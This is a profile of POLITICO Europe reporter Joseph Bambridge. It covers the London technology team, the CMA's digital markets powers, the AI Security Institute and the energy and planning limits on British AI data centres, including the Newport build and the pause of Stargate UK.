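# Joseph Bambridge, technology and competition reporter at POLITICO Europe

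## Who is Joseph Bambridge, and what is known of the career?

Joseph Bambridge is a journalist who covers technology and competition policy in the United Kingdom for POLITICO Europe, the European edition of the news organisation POLITICO. The German publisher Axel Springer owns the edition, which launched in 2015. Bambridge reports on how the British government handles artificial intelligence and how the country's competition regulator handles the large companies that dominate digital markets.

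Little about Bambridge's career is public. Bambridge co-wrote *Planning, power and politics threaten Britain's AI dreams* (Bristow, Earl and Bambridge, 2025), a November 2025 article about data centres, which house the computers that run AI models. *Rishi bides his time on AI* (Manancourt, Bristow and Clarke, 2024), a February 2024 issue of POLITICO's Morning Technology newsletter, ends with thanks to "Oscar Williams, Joseph Bambridge and the production team". Williams was the team's editor, but the credit doesn't give Bambridge's role. Bambridge's education, earlier posts and date of joining POLITICO are not on the public record.

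Far more is public about the newsroom.

### POLITICO Pro and Morning Technology

Alongside its free website, POLITICO runs POLITICO Pro, a paid subscription service for people who work in or around government. In the German Marshall Fund's *Digital Media Partnership*, POLITICO describes the customers as organisations that need to follow policy as it develops. Subscribers receive daily newsletters, breaking news alerts, and longer articles and analysis.

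The service began covering British technology policy in February 2023. Tobitt (2023) reported in *Politico launches new Pro subscription product on UK tech policy*, an article for the trade publication Press Gazette, that a new London team would produce a morning newsletter, alerts and articles from 27 February, following POLITICO's earlier work in Washington and Brussels. Williams promised subscribers that the team would closely track the government's technology policy and the plans of Labour, which was then in opposition and won the general election the following year.

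The issue of Tuesday 6 February 2024 gives a fair idea of how such a newsletter is put together. One reporter leads, in this case Manancourt, who wrote the greeting. Bristow and Clarke contributed, and readers could send tips to any of the three. The issue takes about ten minutes to read. It opens with three headlines, followed by the main story, the day's business in Parliament, foreign news, a section on online safety, staff moves and short items. Much of it summarises other sources, with links to Reuters, the Washington Post, City A.M. and government documents, but some is the team's own reporting. For instance, the reporters had heard that ministers were not pressing ahead with a review of social media's effects on under-16s, and they noted hints of this in recent government statements.

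The main story concerned the Conservative government's long-awaited response to the consultation on its AI white paper, which had promised a light-touch approach. Ministers accepted that they might one day want "targeted binding measures" for the most advanced general-purpose models. But they set no threshold that would trigger a law, and Manancourt and colleagues judged that Britain was more or less where it had been ten months before. They quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who warned that further delay could leave the country unable to prevent harm, because a law takes a year or longer to pass. They also gave the case for waiting, which was that the European Union had just agreed the first AI rulebook of its kind and Britain could watch how enforcement went before writing its own.

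They were also sceptical about the £10 million the government was offering to help regulators apply existing rules to AI. As many as 90 regulators would have to bid for it, and an equal split among 90 would give each about £110,000.

All this went out before the government had published the full text, which was due later that day. Such early notice is a large part of what subscribers pay for. The job advertisements give some idea of who the subscribers are. The technology department, a public affairs agency and the cybersecurity firm Darktrace were all hiring. Vodafone wanted a government affairs manager while regulators and MPs were examining its planned merger with Three.

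### The London technology team

Two of the 2023 notices differ slightly on who led the expanded UK tech coverage. Roush (2023), in *Manancourt to lead UK tech coverage for Politico* on the trade site Talking Biz News, described Vincent Manancourt as leading it as senior technology reporter. Tobitt described Oscar Williams as overseeing the team as UK tech and trade editor. Most likely Williams edited and Manancourt led the reporting. Manancourt had worked for POLITICO in Brussels since December 2019, mainly on data protection, and Williams came from the New Statesman, where he had been technology editor.

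Tom Bristow joined at the launch as technology reporter. He had been investigations editor at the regional publisher Archant, then a curator and fact-checker for Meta. Mark Scott, the chief technology correspondent, and Annabelle Dickson, a political correspondent, supported the new team from outside it. Laurie Clarke arrived in May 2023, according to The Org's staff profile *Laurie Clarke*, which also lists earlier jobs at WIRED UK and New Statesman Tech and a period of freelancing.

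Manancourt left at the end of 2024. In *Tech reporter Manancourt joins policy and comms firm*, Roush (2024) reported on 12 December that he had joined Milltown Partners, a policy and communications advisory firm. Roush also wrote that Manancourt's 2021 investigation into data security failures at Amazon contributed to a €746 million fine from regulators.

In April 2025 the team had a vacancy for a reporter. On 2 May, Roush (2025) announced in *Politico hires Clifton as tech reporter in Europe* that Mizy Judah Clifton would start in London on 12 May, after a fellowship at the news site Semafor and a job as an editorial assistant at the Daily Mirror. None of these notices mentions Bambridge, and neither the vacancy nor the newsletter credit shows when Bambridge joined. Bristow was still there in November 2025, when Bristow and Bambridge shared the data centre byline.

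### The competition beat

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers and polices market power. For most of its existence it had the same powers over technology firms as over any others. It could block or unwind a merger, or pursue a company for breaking competition law. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 added a more direct power, which took effect in January 2025. The CMA can now designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity if it finds that the company has substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance. It can then write rules of conduct for that company alone, and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

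The CMA turned first to search engines and mobile platforms. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Microsoft, its first outside those two areas (Henty and Bayliss, 2026, in *In Competition*, a law firm's monthly update).

In April 2024, Tsoi and Ghosh (2024) reported in *U.K.’s antitrust watchdog sounds the alarm over Big Tech AI grip* that the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, was already worried about an "interconnected web" of deals through which the biggest American technology companies had taken stakes in many of the most promising AI start-ups. Such deals can give a company influence over a young rival without a full takeover, so merger control may not cover them. For a reporter who covers both technology and competition, as Bambridge does, a story about who funds an AI developer can easily become a competition story.

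There has also been a dispute about the CMA's independence since January 2025, when its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, left. Eben and Reader (2025), in *The big growth reset in competition law*, call the departure politically charged and count the period among the most turbulent in the authority's history. The government had given the CMA a "steer" to support growth and investment, and the CMA responded by consulting on new guidance and procedures under four headings: pace, predictability, proportionality and process. Early in 2026 Doug Gurr, a former Amazon executive, made his case for the chair to a parliamentary committee. Yan (2026), in *Former Amazon Boss Takes Charge of UK Antitrust Strategy*, treats the appointment as another step in a British strategy to attract investment from large technology companies, and notes that Gurr can shape the regulator's strategy for five years.

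Ministers want investment from the same companies that the CMA is supposed to restrain, and a regulator whose chair has just gone in those circumstances may hesitate to upset them. The Microsoft investigation suggests that the CMA is still willing to act, and Henty and Bayliss think the government's "regulate for growth" agenda gives its interventions political support. But opening an investigation is much easier than finishing one with binding rules, so the Microsoft case does not settle whether the CMA will restrain these companies.

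### The AI Security Institute and the AI bill

The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the government body that tests advanced AI models for serious risks. Morning Technology followed it closely under its earlier name. The February 2024 issue reported that AISI had begun testing models before their release. It also reported that Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield were joining as research directors, while two other senior staff, David Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury, were leaving after less than six months.

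The name change came with a sharper focus on national security, which not everyone welcomed. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought the institute's concern with AI risk was already too narrow. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti proposes an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI.

Events in 2026 somewhat supported the focus on security. In April AISI evaluated Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. She planned to cooperate with France, Germany and Canada, among others, in a field that the United States and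 China dominate. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) records the minister Kanishka Narayan telling the Commons on 20 May that AISI was one of very few labs anywhere to have worked with all the leading developers before they deployed their models.

That access has depended on the companies' cooperation. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised the AI bill, which was supposed to impose legal obligations on developers of the most powerful models, but repeatedly delayed it. Late in 2025, Bristow reported for POLITICO that the bill was unlikely to appear. The newsletter's account of the Conservative white paper shows that the hesitation began before Labour took office.

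Andy Burnham had become prime minister by 20 July 2026, and Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) discussed British AI policy that month in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. On 8 September, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that the government was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. It would not support the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a separate proposal from the MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Figueiredo thought Sobel's bill was unlikely to become law but showed the pressure on ministers to legislate specifically for AI.

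## What has Bambridge reported about technology and AI in Britain?

Bambridge's only confirmed reporting on AI is the data centre article that shares a byline with Bristow and Nicholas Earl. POLITICO published it on 12 November 2025, and its sister title E&E News ran it the next day. The byline doesn't show what each reporter found or wrote.

There are no other confirmed articles by Bambridge, whether on AISI, the AI bill, AI and copyright, or the CMA and cloud computing, and no confirmed public remarks on AI. Bambridge has very probably written more, since POLITICO Pro keeps much of its reporting for subscribers. One article can't show how a reporter's coverage has developed, but this one contains a prediction that can be tested against a year of events.

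### The case from Newport

Bristow and colleagues report that Microsoft is building five data centre buildings in Newport, South Wales, on a former industrial site still marked on local road signs as a radiator factory. The buildings cover more ground than three football pitches. Microsoft says it is responding to "exploding demand" for the computing power that AI needs.

Microsoft chose the Newport area because its heavy factories, which used a great deal of energy, left behind infrastructure that data centres can use. The reporters see doubts about whether Britain as a whole can supply enough energy to keep up with data centres, and they call this an urgent problem for the government's AI ambitions. According to the summary under the headline, new projects and the billions of pounds of investment they bring are at risk without reform of energy and planning.

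Newport is therefore a favourable case. A developer who picks a site without an existing grid connection may have to queue for a new one.

### Connections and prices

Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) point out in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that the government admits some data centre projects face waits of fifteen years in that queue. These are presumably the worst cases, but even five years would be a long time for a company that wants computing power for AI now.

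Electricity is also expensive in Britain. Cavanaugh and Singer put the industrial price at three times the American one and among the highest in Europe. A data centre runs day and night, so its owner pays that difference for as long as it operates. Building on an old factory site can shorten a developer's wait, but it doesn't lower the price of electricity.

They also report that 80 per cent of the country's operational data centre capacity is in London, while the thousands of jobs and billions in investment promised to the north-east of England have yet to arrive, so Microsoft's choice of South Wales is still unusual. If the reporters are right about why Newport appealed, other former industrial areas should appeal too, but as of July 2026 most capacity was still in London.

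### The pause of Stargate UK

In April 2026, OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, paused Stargate UK, its flagship British data centre project. The investment manager JM Finn wrote that month that OpenAI had cited long waits for grid connections, high energy prices and the planning system. Electric Insights' *Britain’s AI ambitions depend on the grid* attributes the pause only "partly" to energy costs.

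In JM Finn's account, a large investment stalled over energy and planning, almost exactly as POLITICO had warned in its article five months earlier. Still, both accounts are second-hand, and a company that wants cheaper power has a reason to stress its electricity bill when it explains a delay. The investment was also paused, not cancelled. The episode supports the article's thesis, but it is weaker evidence that Britain is short of electricity, because a developer can turn down power that is available but too expensive.

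Electric Insights also reports that Britain approved nearly £10 billion of data centres in 2025 but built less than £1 billion. Large data centres take time to build, and many of those approved in 2025 could not have been finished that year even if everything had gone well, so the gap does not prove that nine projects in ten are stuck. A project with planning permission still needs a grid connection and a price its owner will pay.

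### The government's remedy

Ministers largely agree with this diagnosis. In its policy paper *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, the UK government says the biggest barriers to investment in AI data centres are slow and inconsistent planning and delays in getting power. It plans to make building easier in selected places, called AI Growth Zones. It also promises to cut the running costs of data centres in zones where extra demand would help the energy system work more efficiently, which could draw some data centres away from London.

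The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) summarised the planning measures in January. The government would consult on writing AI Growth Zones into the National Planning Policy Framework, which guides councils' planning decisions. It would provide councils with a national team of data centre planning experts, and ministers could take over the final decision where necessary to protect sites for future expansion. A new national policy statement would set out when a data centre counts as a nationally significant infrastructure project, a category with its own consent process, and whether data centres should have the same priority status as low-carbon energy projects. The government would also look at cutting the time for such consents from 18 months to 12.

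These measures address the planning problems the article describes, but do much less about power. Cutting six months from a planning decision helps, but it makes little difference to a developer who faces a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection. The planning framework also applies only to England, so changing it would not help if a case like Newport's arose in Wales again.

Stargate UK is also an awkward case for the policy. Electric Insights describes it as the intended centrepiece of the North East's AI Growth Zone, so OpenAI paused a project in one of the places where the government had promised to make building easier. This suggests that Growth Zone status alone isn't enough to keep an investor, but it doesn't show that the zones have failed, since many of the reforms were new or still under consultation.

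### How much power Britain would need

Nobody knows how large the demand will be. Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, gives the official estimate that Great Britain had 1.6 gigawatts of data centre capacity in autumn 2024. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Breese also says the UK is expected to have 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts in 2030, roughly two to four times the 2024 figure. JM Finn estimates that data centres account for around 2 per cent of Britain's electricity demand today and expects that share to more than double by 2030.

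The two ends of the range differ by 3 gigawatts, nearly twice what the country had in 2024, so the reporters' doubt about supply is hard to settle. A grid that could cope with the lower figure might fall well short of the higher one. If the government builds for the higher figure and the data centres go elsewhere, somebody has to pay for the unused capacity.

Large data centres also pose a climate problem that faster planning would not solve. Electric Insights reports growing worries that they will make it harder for Britain to meet its legal limits on emissions and its Clean Power 2030 targets, which aim for a largely clean electricity supply by that year. Data centres could raise emissions much more than people first expected. They would also compete for electricity with heat pumps and electric cars, so a government that speeds up data centres has to decide who else waits for power.

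### A shortage as a safeguard

In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an audience at the Politico Pub during the Labour Party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape human control. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

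Breese notes that this fits badly with the government's plans for data centres. At the same event, Narayan put current capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts, below his own department's figure for 2024, and said he wanted more so that Britain could control a minimum amount of computing power itself. The shortage is a poor substitute for a law because ministers are trying to end it. There is also no agreement on how much computing power superintelligence would need.

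The copyright argument isn't much stronger. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material may infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil lawsuit by the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Buyers thought Narayan was really describing how hard and expensive it is to license enough data.
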